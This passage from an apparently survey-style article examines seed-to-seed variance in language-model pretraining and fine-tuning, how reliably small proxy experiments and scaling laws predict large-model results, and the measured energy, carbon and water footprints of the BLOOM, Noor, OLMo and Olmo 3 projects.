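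They also averaged each score over six checkpoints from the second half of training, which requires only extra testing. For grammar, the effect at the last checkpoint had the opposite sign to the effect in the averaged scores in six of 12 combinations of model size and training data. For the average of ten tests, the two signs always matched. Averaging checkpoints removes some noise, but all the checkpoints of a run share its seed, so treating them as independent runs would be pseudoreplication.

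The four extra runs used about 4,700 GPU-hours and 8% as many tokens as all the paper's experiments at 3 billion parameters. Yamaguchi and colleagues ran every other setting once, citing compute. Those single runs include the 7-billion-parameter model, for which they report a gain of 1.0 point.

### A five-seed comparison of training data

Researchers often judge a data set by pretraining small models on it. Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ReScraper*, built a small language model that cleans web pages and used this approach to compare it with other cleaning methods, including UltraX. Their main score averages 22 tasks, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100. At 400 million parameters, they trained five models with different random seeds on their own data and five on UltraX data. The average score was 15.4 with their data and 14.2 with UltraX data, with standard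 deviations just under 0.4. The worst of their five runs scored higher than the best UltraX run.

This is strong evidence against luck, but only for that pair. The strongest competitor at this size was a set of cleaning rules from the FineWeb data set, which scored 14.65 in its only run, against 15.35 for ReScraper in the main comparison. With a σ of about 0.37, the difference between two single runs has to be about 1.0 point to be significant. ReScraper's 0.7-point lead, which the paper gives as a relative improvement of 4.7%, could therefore be luck. The gap is still just short of significance if ReScraper's five-seed average is used instead of its single score.

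At 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, ReScraper led its best competitor by about 1.2 points. That lead would be significant if σ were the same as at 400 million parameters, but Yu and colleagues did not measure σ at the larger sizes. They explain that pretraining takes a lot of compute and that they are "following common practice". One run took 26 GPU-hours at 400 million parameters and 740 at 2.8 billion. The ten small runs therefore used about 2% of the project's 14,643 GPU-hours, while ten runs at the largest size would have taken about half as many GPU-hours as the whole project.

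### Small differences in loss

Researchers can detect much smaller effects by measuring loss instead of test scores. In *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether keeping the rows of a network's weight matrices at right angles to one another helps. They report averages over seeds for models with 360 million to 3.1 billion parameters. In the smallest model, applying the constraint to blocks of eight rows changed the loss by about 0.001, too little to distinguish from no effect. Applying it to blocks of 32 rows raised the loss by 0.004 to 0.005.

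That precision applied to web text similar to the training data. On computer code, mathematical proofs and scientific papers, the loss varied by 0.06 to 0.10 between runs of the same configuration, and no ranking of the methods emerged. An estimate of σ from one kind of text can therefore be badly wrong for another.

Hu and colleagues also found errors that more seeds would not have exposed. They re-examined five published methods that claimed gains from similar constraints and traced each gain to another cause. For example, the released code for POET stored the numbers in both POET and the standard method it was compared with at low precision, which hurt the standard method more. Repeating that comparison would have made POET's misleading 0.031 lead in loss look more certain, but using higher precision for both methods shrank the lead to 0.009.

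### Failed runs in fine-tuning

On some tests, results vary far more between fine-tuning runs than between pretraining runs, even though fine-tuning usually starts every run from the same pretrained weights. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, on 13 tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two standard collections of language tests, using five random seeds per task. The standard deviation of accuracy (which the paper labels "variance") was 0.07 points for recognising duplicate questions and 0.24 for answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. It was 12.8 for choosing the likelier cause or effect of an event and 18.2 for judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE).

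The standard deviation of 18.2 for RTE probably reflects failed runs. The five runs averaged 69.6%. Two runs at about 47%, no better than chance, and three at about 84.5% would produce that average and standard deviation. RTE is also part of GLUE, where the runs averaged 84.0%. When a few runs fail, the standard deviation doesn't describe either the good runs or the bad ones very well, and a single run doesn't show how often failures happen.

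Zhou and colleagues also compared individual predictions. Two runs gave different answers to about 5% of the yes-or-no questions, even though accuracy hardly varied. On a task about word meanings, where scores had a standard deviation of 2.8 points, their answers differed on 21% of the questions. These differences matter when someone acts on each answer separately, as in medical diagnosis. Larger training sets were only weakly associated with a smaller spread in scores, and no seed was best across tasks.

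Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a similar failure in a much larger model, with 35 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned to reason in Greek. Their three runs, which differed only in the seed, scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The low run did worse on logic and left out the required final line in 41% of its answers, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. Formatting failures therefore probably explain part of the gap of nearly 8 points.

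Comparing identical training runs invalidated five conclusions that the researchers had already written down, because the accuracy differences behind those conclusions were all smaller than the gap between the identical runs. One accuracy effect held up, a 6.9-point difference between training recipes, which the researchers had estimated from 15 separately trained models.

Other results barely depended on the seed. All three models reasoned in Greek, which the original model had not done on any of 1,000 Greek questions. Their typical reasoning length ranged from 132 to 152 words. One run was enough to detect the switch to Greek, although three were too few to measure accuracy precisely.

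### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model tries an action or an answer and receives a reward, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The model's behaviour determines what it learns from next, so small early differences can grow. Researchers documented this problem in games and simulated robots years before reinforcement learning became a standard part of language-model training.

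In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a simulated robot to run, repeating the training ten times with identical hyperparameters and different seeds. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed so much that they could have come from two different algorithms. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues trained several algorithms 100 times each on a set of Atari games. They found that the handful of runs in a typical paper could mislead readers about which algorithm was better, and recommended reporting confidence intervals instead of single scores.

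*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested language models whose developers had reported gains from reinforcement learning. Many of the gains shrank under uniform test conditions. One reason was the small size of popular tests such as the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. It has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can score several points higher or lower when it is tested again.

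Those seeds control how a finished model answers, so changing them requires no new training. Repeating the test takes little compute and removes this noise, but it does not show how much the model itself would differ if its developers repeated the reinforcement learning.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos used different safeguards when they applied reinforcement learning to their Greek model. They wrote down their predictions before training and trained a control with random rewards. The share of answers without the required final line fell from 24% to 2.5%, while the control's share stayed about the same. The control makes it unlikely that additional training alone caused the improvement, but it does not measure how much the result would vary between seeds. The model also followed an explicit instruction to think in English more often, but the increase of 9.1 points was below the threshold they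 had set for success.

### The single-seed habit

In a 2022 analysis cited by Zhou and colleagues, Bethard judged that more than half of 85 papers on language processing used random seeds in risky ways, and found that 24 relied on one fixed seed. Some expensive experiments still rely largely on single runs. Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated only one configuration, Yu and colleagues repeated only their smallest model size, and Cagnasso and colleagues reported one loss value per setting for models up to 7 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues show that a group with enough compute can average results over several seeds at 3.1 billion parameters.

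Single runs are also weak evidence that two methods perform equally well. Cagnasso and colleagues describe their method's loss of 2.368 on a 7-billion-parameter model as nearly identical to the 2.367 of a method that sends eight times as much data between machines. If the standard deviation between runs (σ) were 0.01, either method could actually be better by almost 0.03, which is nearly half the 0.06 gap between the best and worst methods in that comparison.

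Cost is a good reason not to repeat a large pretraining run, but a weaker reason not to repeat post-training. Each learning-rate trial in Olmo 3 32B's post-training took about 9,200 GPU-hours, less than 1% of the GPU-hours used to pretrain the model. At $2 per GPU-hour, repeating one trial with ten seeds would cost about $184,000, while ten pretraining runs would cost $21 million.

### Which claims one run can support

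If two recipes are each run once, their results must differ by more than about 2.8σ for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The table applies this rule to the measured spreads. The thresholds are rough because each σ comes from only three to five runs. The rule also works poorly when the spread comes from occasional failures.

| Training and score | σ, in points | Difference needed between two single runs |
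|---|---|---|
| Pretraining at 3 billion parameters, average of ten tests | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| Pretraining at 400 million parameters, average of 22 tasks | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| Pretraining at 3 billion parameters, grammar test | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Fine-tuning RoBERTa-large, word meanings | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| Fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model, Greek reasoning | 4.4 | 12 |
| Fine-tuning RoBERTa-large, cause and effect | 12.8 | 36 |

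One pretraining run per recipe can therefore be enough to support a claim about an average over many tests, if the difference is more than about a point and neither loss curve shows a failure. It is not enough for a claim about a gain of a few tenths of a point, and often not enough for a claim about a single test. After fine-tuning, even a difference of 5 or 10 points in accuracy can be luck, although one run can still show a complete change in behaviour, such as a switch of language.

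By this rule, Olmo 3 32B's 12.6-point lead over Marin 32B in mathematics would be significant unless σ were above about 4.5 points. That threshold is several times the pretraining spreads in the table, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole lead. But the comparison does not show which differences between the recipes mattered.

This conclusion extrapolates from much smaller runs. Even the 7-billion-parameter model that Madaan and colleagues trained ten times used only about 1/120 as much compute per run as Olmo 3 32B. The spread could shrink with scale, since large models usually train on large batches, which Yamaguchi and colleagues expect to reduce noise. But failures could also become more common, and the two outliers at 410 million parameters are slight evidence of this. Nobody can tell from a single run which effect is larger at 32 billion parameters.

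## Small experiments used in place of large ones

Developers rely on small training runs, called proxy experiments, instead of repeating large ones. Sometimes they want to forecast a number, such as the large model's loss or test score. More often they want to choose between options, such as two sets of training data, and only need to know which would produce the better large model. A method that works well for one of these purposes can work badly for the other.

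### Fitting a scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that links a model's loss to its size, its training data or its compute. To obtain one, a team trains a ladder of small models, each larger than the last, and keeps the other settings in proportion, for example by giving every model 100 training tokens per parameter. It then fits a curve to the final losses, commonly

L(C) = A / C^α + E

C is the compute of a run. The team adjusts A, α and E until the curve passes as close as possible to the measured losses. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The other term is the part of the loss that more compute reduces, and each doubling of C divides it by 2^α. To predict the large run's loss, the team puts that run's planned compute into the formula.

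Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, give a compact example that uses model size instead of compute. They trained models of 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters on the same 200 million tokens. With N as the number of parameters in billions, they obtained

L(N) = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

The curve falls from about 3.8 at the smallest size to about 3.47 at the largest and levels off at an estimated limit of 3.43. Across three seeds, that estimate varied by at most 0.02, which is more than half the distance between the largest model and the limit. The formula has three adjustable constants and was fitted to only four measurements, so a close fit is weak evidence that the curve continues the same way at larger sizes.

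Users care about what a model can do, so teams often add a second curve that converts loss to test accuracy. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, use

Accuracy(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Plotted against loss, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve. It starts near the score for guessing, climbs as the loss falls, and flattens near a ceiling. Any error in the predicted loss causes an error in the predicted accuracy, which is largest where the curve is steep.

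The last step is to train the large model and compare its scores with the prediction. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) used models of up to 1 billion parameters to predict the scores of OLMo 2 13B, a predecessor of Olmo 3. Their prediction was off by 2.3% of the true value for the average of 30 tests, and by 38.6% for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They also note that a large model's score fluctuates from one late checkpoint to the next, so a prediction with an error smaller than that fluctuation was partly lucky.

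A single large run tests the forecast only for the recipe the team chose, so it can't show whether a rejected recipe would have done better.

### Ranking data sets at a small size

Magnusson and colleagues filled that gap by training the large model on every option. They assembled 25 pretraining data sets from well-known web collections, varying the filtering, mixing and removal of duplicates. They trained models of 14 sizes on each data set, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds per size, or 1,050 models in all. All three seeds ran to completion at 1 billion parameters, but at smaller sizes they stopped the second and third seeds early to save compute.

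The 25 data sets form 300 pairs. For each pair, the researchers checked whether the data set that did better at a small model size also did better at 1 billion parameters, judged by the average of ten multiple-choice tests over the three seeds. They call the share of pairs predicted correctly decision accuracy, and guessing would give 50%. Decision accuracy was about 80% using models of 150 million parameters, so the prediction was wrong for about 60 pairs.

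This is a good return on the compute, because training all 25 small models once takes about half as much compute as training one large model. Every model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so compute grew with the square of model size, and a run at 150 million parameters took about 2% as much as one at 1 billion.

Many of the pairs ranked wrongly were probably near-ties, where choosing the worse data set makes little difference. For some data sets, the standard deviation between seeds at 1 billion parameters was as high as 2 points on most tests, so it is sometimes uncertain which data set is better even at that size. But the 80% figure is for pairs, and the best of the 25 data sets at the small size could be the best at the large size less often than that.

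Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight versions of the scaling-law procedure on the same models. None chose data sets more accurately than ranking them at one model size with the same compute. This is surprising because ranking at one size means assuming that the order never changes, while a fitted curve can predict that one data set will overtake another. The curves often crossed, though the researchers found it hard to tell real crossings from noise. Fitting a separate curve for each data set probably adds about as much error as it removes.

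The main limit of *DataDecide* is that its target model has only 1 billion parameters. Pretraining Olmo 3 32B took about 1,500 times as much compute as the largest runs in the experiment, so a team training a model of that size would be using the 1-billion-parameter model as a proxy too. Nobody has measured decision accuracy from 1 billion parameters to 32 billion.

### Tests that separate models despite noise

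How well small models predict which data set will work best for a large model depends heavily on the test. Magnusson and colleagues could rank data sets on ARC Easy, a set of science questions, with a hundred-thousandth of the large model's compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, even models with several hundred million parameters did little better than guessing.

Heineman and colleagues explain much of this difference with two quantities:

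signal = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ average score, across models of similar compute

noise = standard deviation ÷ average score, across the last checkpoints of one run

A test is useful for choosing between data sets if the models' scores differ widely (the signal) relative to the random variation in each score (the noise). Among the tests compared, the ratio of signal to noise accounted for 63% of the variation in decision accuracy, while neither signal nor noise alone correlated much with it. A high ratio doesn't guarantee accurate decisions. For example, SQuAD, a reading test, had one of the highest ratios among models of 1 billion parameters, but scores from small models identified the right data set in only 60% of pairs. Signal is also calculated from only the highest and lowest scoring models, so one unusually bad data set can inflate it.

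The ratio is lowest for abilities that small models lack. If every small model fails nearly all the problems in a mathematics test, their scores are all near zero and their order is mostly luck. Heineman and colleagues therefore tried replacing accuracy with bits per byte, which measures how much probability a model gives to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. A model can improve on this measure long before it gets any answers right. The table shows how often results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two data sets would be better for models with 1 billion.

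| Test | Correct choices using accuracy | Correct choices using bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (science questions) | 93% | 93% |
| HellaSwag (likeliest continuation) | 74% | 95% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 55% | 80% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74% | 96% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46% | 77% |
| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 51% | 90% |
| Average score on all 30 tests | 77% | 84% |

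A benchmark can be useful for forecasting a large model's accuracy but not for choosing its data. On SocialIQA, the scaling law predicted the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy to within 0.4%, but choosing data by accuracy at 150 million parameters was hardly better than chance.

The gains in mathematics are less useful than they look. Heineman and colleagues used the same measure at both sizes, so the 90% for Minerva MATH is the success rate at predicting which large model gives more probability to correct solutions. Magnusson and colleagues tried to predict which large model solves more problems. A probability measure at the small size raised their decision accuracy for programming from near chance to about 80%, but accuracy for mathematics stayed near chance. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) also cites evidence that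 on many tasks, abilities still appear abruptly even with a smoother measure.

Two other remedies need no new training. Heineman and colleagues kept only the 16 subjects with the best signal-to-noise ratios from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and decision accuracy rose by 2.6%. Many of the subjects with low ratios also had many wrongly marked questions. Averaging each model's score over its last few checkpoints, at both sizes, raised decision accuracy on the 30-test average from 68.9% to 71.3% for models with 60 million parameters.

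### Cheap estimates of run-to-run variance

Small experiments can also stand in for repeated large runs when a team wants to know σ, the spread between seeds.

Repeating only the end of training is one way to estimate how much a model's scores vary by chance. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested whether a model learns faster if each training document comes with its web address. They trained each model once, but finished the standard 1.6-billion-parameter model three times from the 90% point, on different data each time. The standard deviation was 0.1 points for the average of ten tests and up to 0.9 for single tests. The two extra endings took about 300 GPU-hours, while two extra full runs would have taken about 3,100.

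The three copies shared their starting weights and the first nine tenths of their data, so this method does not measure the variation those choices contribute or catch failures that begin before the last tenth. The learning rate had also fallen to about an eighth of its peak by then, so the weights could not move very far. The figure of 0.1 is therefore probably too low. Because it comes from only three runs, even the true value for the last tenth alone could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.6. The method that Gao and colleagues proposed raised the average score by 1.0 point, which would still be significant with a σ of 0.25, the value from Yamaguchi and colleagues' full repeats at 3 billion parameters, but not with a σ of 0.4.

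The spread of a test's scores across late checkpoints of a single run can estimate noise with even less compute, since it takes no extra training. To test this, Heineman and colleagues trained ten 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights and ten that differed only in data order. Tests whose scores varied more across late checkpoints also varied more between these models. Across tests, the checkpoint spread accounted for 82% of the variation in noise from starting weights and 86% for data order.

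The spread in scores across late checkpoints is a good guide to which tests are noisy. But its correlation with the spread across seeds would be just as high if the seed spread were always twice as large, so the correlation doesn't establish that a team can use one spread in place of the other in a significance test.

Other researchers repeat full runs but only with small models, as Yu and colleagues did with five seeds at 400 million parameters. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) ran three seeds of a 78-million-parameter model. Based on these runs, they treat differences in loss below 0.002 bits per byte as unresolved, and they applied this threshold to single runs of up to 2 billion parameters. Repeating full runs captures all the sources of randomness, including early ones. But applying the results to larger models assumes that σ stays about the same as models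 grow, and checking that would require large repeated runs.

### Results that reverse with size

Running a small experiment with more seeds won't show what works best for a large model if the answer changes with size. Yu and colleagues compared ways to clean web pages. At 400 million parameters, the cleaning rules from the FineWeb data set beat those from RefinedWeb by 2.1 points, but at 1.4 billion, RefinedWeb's rules won by 2.3 points. Both gaps are about twice what noise would explain, if σ at the larger size is similar to the value they measured at 400 million.

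Their results allow a small test of decision accuracy. They compared eight versions of the data, including the uncleaned text, which makes 28 pairs. The order was the same at 400 million and 1.4 billion parameters for 18 pairs (64%), and at 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion for 26 pairs (93%). The second step was also a much smaller increase in compute, fourfold instead of twelvefold. Their own method came first at all three sizes, so a team that only wanted the winner would have chosen correctly from the smallest models.

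A difference measured in small models can also shrink or grow in larger ones without reversing. When Yu and colleagues applied the same cleaning rules to the output of four programs that extract text from web pages, the scores differed by up to 1.9 points at 400 million parameters but only 0.3 points at 1.4 billion. Gao and colleagues found larger gains from web addresses in models with billions of parameters than in one with 600 million, though they call the trend noisy.

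Repeated data probably explains part of the reversal between FineWeb and RefinedWeb. All the cleaning methods started from the same pool of pages, but FineWeb's stricter rules kept less of it, so models trained on FineWeb ran out of new text sooner. The small models went through FineWeb's text 1.6 times and RefinedWeb's 1.2 times. The models with 1.4 billion parameters went through FineWeb's text 5.6 times and RefinedWeb's 4.1 times.

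Chai and Xiong trained models of eight sizes on the same 1 billion tokens and varied the number of passes, or epochs. The best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports a reversal over an even smaller range of model sizes. On text derived from Wikipedia, 36 repetitions worked better than 24 at 35 million parameters but worse at 80 million.

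In this case the failure has a known cause and a remedy. According to Chai and Xiong, the harm from repetition depends on

z = (epochs − 1) × parameters ÷ unique tokens

A larger model trained on the same text has less unique text per parameter, so each extra pass harms its performance more. In experiments that increased the amount of unique text in proportion to model size, the best number of epochs hardly changed. A team with limited data should therefore shrink the data along with the model in its small experiments.

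Small experiments often can't predict a large model's score on an individual test. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) found that small runs could predict a large model's average error over many tests, but that predictions for single tests were much noisier. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined the models from that study and from *DataDecide*, and found that, more often than not, a test had no predictable scaling curve. Some scores rose and then fell as models grew, some showed no trend, and some stayed flat and then jumped. A test that scaled smoothly with one data set could also fail to do so with another. According to the paper, better ways of measuring and fitting might fix some of these cases.

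### Small models need more tuning

Some small experiments appear to fail only because they were poorly tuned. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a scaling law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models of up to 268 million. They could not find a reliable law with 4 or 16 hyperparameter settings per model size. With 64 settings the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

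Good hyperparameter settings are rarer for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A team that tries 16 random settings therefore has a 27% chance of missing that range at the smaller size, but only about a 0.5% chance at the larger one. Its small models then look worse than they should by varying amounts, and a curve fitted to their results mispredicts the loss of larger models. According to Lourie and colleagues, Porian and colleagues (2024) traced the field's best-known disagreement, over how fast training data should grow with model size, partly to how researchers had tuned hyperparameters at different sizes.

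Proper tuning is affordable at this scale. A model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one GPU, so trying 256 settings costs at most about $500 at $2 an hour. Lourie and colleagues used their approach to study where in a network to put normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through it in a stable range. They found in small experiments what the field had taken years to settle, that placing the layers before each main operation works better as models grow. They are more cautious about forecasting exact losses, because small errors compound along the curve.

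For comparing data sets, the learning rate is the main problem. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained models of 125 million parameters on a web data set and on a version of it with more duplicates removed. The original won at one learning rate, and the other version won at a slightly higher one. The shaded errors came from three seeds, so the researchers had at least some protection against luck. They explain the reversal with an approximation for a single training step:

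change in test loss ≈ −η × (alignment) + ½η² × (curvature)

Here η is the learning rate. Alignment measures how far the training data pushes the weights in the direction that the test text requires, and curvature measures the harm from overshooting. Halving η halves the alignment term but quarters the curvature term, so at very low rates the ranking depends almost entirely on alignment.

Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small models at a tiny learning rate. They ranked 23 data sets this way using models of 125 million parameters, then compared the ranking with one from models of 1 billion parameters, each tuned for its own data. The rank correlation was above 0.95, where 1 would mean an identical order. Their mathematical proof covers only a simplified kind of network. They also ranked the data sets by loss, and a model with lower loss may still do worse on a given test.

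Their work also qualifies the 80% from *DataDecide*. Magnusson and colleagues set the learning rate by a formula that depended on model size but not on the data. A company that tunes its final run to its chosen data set could get a different success rate.

### The share of questions a small budget can answer

Nobody has counted how many research questions a small budget can settle, and the available figures cover narrower tasks. Experiments on small models correctly predict which of two data sets will be better for training a 1-billion-parameter model about 80% of the time, when the score is an average over many tests. Predicting the score on a single test works less often, and Lourie and colleagues cite a finding that as few as 39% of tests scale reliably. When the small models lack an ability, such as solving mathematics problems, the evidence so far suggests that predictions based on them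 are about as accurate as guessing.

Small experiments seem most promising for questions about a network's design, provided that the team tunes thoroughly and asks which option is better rather than how much better. The evidence comes mainly from one worked example with models of up to 268 million parameters.

These rates were also measured over modest jumps in scale. Most of the tests above end at 1 or 2 billion parameters, and the one that reached 13 billion parameters covered forecasts for only one recipe. Extending *DataDecide* to larger targets would be expensive, since the original took about 820,000 GPU-hours, or about $1.6 million at $2 an hour. That is 78% of the GPU-hours used to pretrain Olmo 3 32B. University groups can use the models *DataDecide* released for free, but few could have paid for the experiments needed to learn how far to trust them.

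## Metered energy, carbon and water in open model projects

A team may run hundreds of small experiments before its final training run, but most developers report only the final run's electricity. Researchers on four open projects (BLOOM, Noor, the OLMo family of models, and its successor Olmo 3) have published fuller accounts from their own records.

### BLOOM's hardware and idle power

BigScience, a year-long workshop of more than a thousand researchers, trained the 176-billion-parameter language model BLOOM on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer in France. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023) estimated the emissions of the final training run in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*. Their estimate, first posted in November 2022, was the first for a large language model to include the manufacture of the hardware and the power that servers draw while idle.

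| Source of emissions | How the researchers estimated it | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs at work | 1.08 million GPU-hours at the rated 400 watts | 24.7 tonnes |
| Idle power | readings taken on the cluster | 14.6 tonnes |
| Manufacture | a share of the hardware's lifetime | 11.2 tonnes |
| Total | | 50.5 tonnes |

Almost half of the 200 kilowatts that the cluster drew while training BLOOM went to keeping the machines ready, and counting only the GPUs' work would have missed it. To measure this idle power, the researchers first turned the servers off and found that the network, storage and cooling drew 27 kilowatts. Turning the servers on without giving them any work added 64 kilowatts, and training added another 109.

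They could not track the GPUs' power throughout the run, so they used the manufacturer's rated maximum, reasoning that the GPUs were almost fully busy. This probably counts some electricity twice, because a GPU's rated power already includes what it draws when idle. At the measured 200 kilowatts, 118 days of training would have used about 570 MWh, compared with 690 MWh in the first two rows of the table. Emissions from electricity would then be about 32 tonnes instead of 39.

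BLOOM's training emissions were low because it ran on French electricity, which produced 57 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Its GPUs used 433 MWh, compared with 324 MWh for OPT, a Meta model of about the same size, but training BLOOM emitted 25 tonnes, compared with 70 for OPT. Outside estimates can be far off if they assume the wrong location. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimates 220 tonnes for BLOOM and attributes the error to its assumptions about where the model was trained and how the electricity was generated.

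BigScience used 3.46 million GPU-hours in all, and the final run accounted for 37% of the emissions from computing. A 104-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained along the way accounted for another 23%. BigScience also released several of the smaller models, so some of the 63% outside the final run came from training models that others could use. Luccioni and colleagues estimated the whole project's emissions at about 124 tonnes, including idle power and hardware manufacturing.

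### Noor's flights and storage

Noor is a set of four Arabic language models with up to 13 billion parameters, developed by the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the French company LightOn. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues, 2022) estimates the project's emissions, including those from travel and data storage. The paper dates from a BigScience workshop in May 2022, about five months before the BLOOM account, but it went online again in October 2026 and could easily be mistaken for a new result. Lakim and colleagues used rated power instead of meter readings, and they left out the manufacture of the hardware because they could find few figures for it.

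The project used an estimated 59 MWh of electricity and emitted an estimated 36.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Training the four models produced 65% of the emissions, and storing and moving data produced 12%. Another 18% came from flights by four scientists, who each made three round trips between Paris and Abu Dhabi. Research and development produced 4%.

That 4% reflects the carbon intensity of the electricity more than the amount of experimenting. The experiments took 16,800 GPU-hours, 22% of the total for experiments and final training. They ran in Luxembourg, where Lakim and colleagues put the carbon intensity at 60 grams per kilowatt-hour, while most of the final training ran in the United Arab Emirates, at 600 grams. Data storage in Bahrain, at 1,188 grams, used a third as much electricity as the experiments but emitted more than six times as much carbon dioxide. If all the computing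 had taken place in France, the project would have emitted 14.9 tonnes, 42% of it from flights.

### OLMo's 813 development runs

*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) covers the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, which range from 20 million to 13 billion parameters. For each run, the researchers logged the GPU power of one server at intervals of less than a second and multiplied it by the number of servers. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* gives the interval as 25 milliseconds.

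Such frequent readings are useful because power varies so much. While OLMo 2 7B was training, each GPU drew over 600 of its rated maximum of 700 watts, but just over 100 watts whenever the servers saved a checkpoint. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) measured whole servers with eight GPUs of the same type and found that even demanding training drew on average no more than 76% of the server's rated 10.2 kilowatts. Estimates from rated power were wrong by 27% to 37%.

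Before the final runs, the OLMo team did 813 development runs to make training more stable and choose starting weights, hyperparameters and data mixtures. About 70% of the resulting emissions came from experiments on models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The table compares the OLMo totals with those for Olmo 3, which Morrison and colleagues published in 2026. A kilolitre (kL) is 1,000 litres.

| | OLMo, carbon dioxide | OLMo, water | Olmo 3, carbon dioxide | Olmo 3, water |
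|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs | 312 tonnes | 1,921 kL | 647 tonnes | 2,512 kL |
| Development | 159 tonnes | 843 kL | 2,757 tonnes | 10,714 kL |
| Generating training data | not included | not included | 675 tonnes | 2,621 kL |
| Manufacture of hardware | 22 tonnes | 5 kL | 172 tonnes | 40 kL |
| Total | 493 tonnes | 2,769 kL | 4,251 tonnes | 15,887 kL |

### Olmo 3 stage by stage

Developing Olmo 3 took about 12.3 GWh of electricity, more than eight times as much as pretraining its 32-billion-parameter model once. The family also includes a 7-billion-parameter model, and each size comes in an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which first writes out a long chain of reasoning.

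Training and experiments took 8.34 million GPU-hours, of which development used 82.2%. The next table divides these hours by stage. Mid-training continues pretraining for a shorter period on carefully chosen data. In preference training, the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

| Stage | GPU-hours, including development | Development share |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4.07 million | 68.5% |
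| Mid-training and data mixing | 2.48 million | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 0.30 million | 92.9% |
| Preference training | 0.07 million | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.41 million | 91.9% |
| All stages | 8.34 million | 82.2% |

Development took up a smaller share of GPU-hours in pretraining than in any other stage because the final pretraining runs were so large. Pretraining still used the most GPU-hours for development, at 2.79 million, followed by mid-training and data mixing at 2.42 million. Together these made up 76% of all development GPU-hours.

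The 82.2% excludes the team's work generating training data with other language models, which took another 4.87 million GPU-hours on Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee. Frontier's chips are slower, so the hours are not directly comparable.

### How much the development share rose

In their 2026 paper, Morrison and colleagues compare the 82.2% with a development share of about 50% in the 2025 account, and call the change an increase of roughly 65%. But the 50% is the ratio of development emissions (159 tonnes) to final training emissions (312 tonnes), not development's share of the total, which was 34%. In GPU-hours, the unit behind the 82.2%, development's share was 41% (680,000 of 1.65 million). *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* makes the same mistake, citing the 2025 account for a development share of "at least half of the total footprint".

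Development's share of GPU-hours doubled from 41% for OLMo to 82% for Olmo 3. For every GPU-hour of final training, the OLMo team used 0.7 GPU-hours on development and the Olmo 3 team used 4.6.

Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to a longer pipeline, in which every added stage needs its own experiments, but their figures suggest that post-training contributed very little. Development took 79% of Olmo 3's GPU-hours for pretraining and mid-training alone, compared with 41% for OLMo over roughly the same stages. Including post-training raises Olmo 3's share only to 82%. Most of the increase came from running many more experiments on pretraining and data selection.

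The four projects do not show a steady trend:

| Project | Year of account | Development share of GPU-hours | Development share of emissions from computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor | 2022 | 22% | 3% |
| BLOOM | 2023 | 69% | 63% |
| OLMo | 2025 | 41% | 34% |
| Olmo 3 | 2026 | 82% | 81% |

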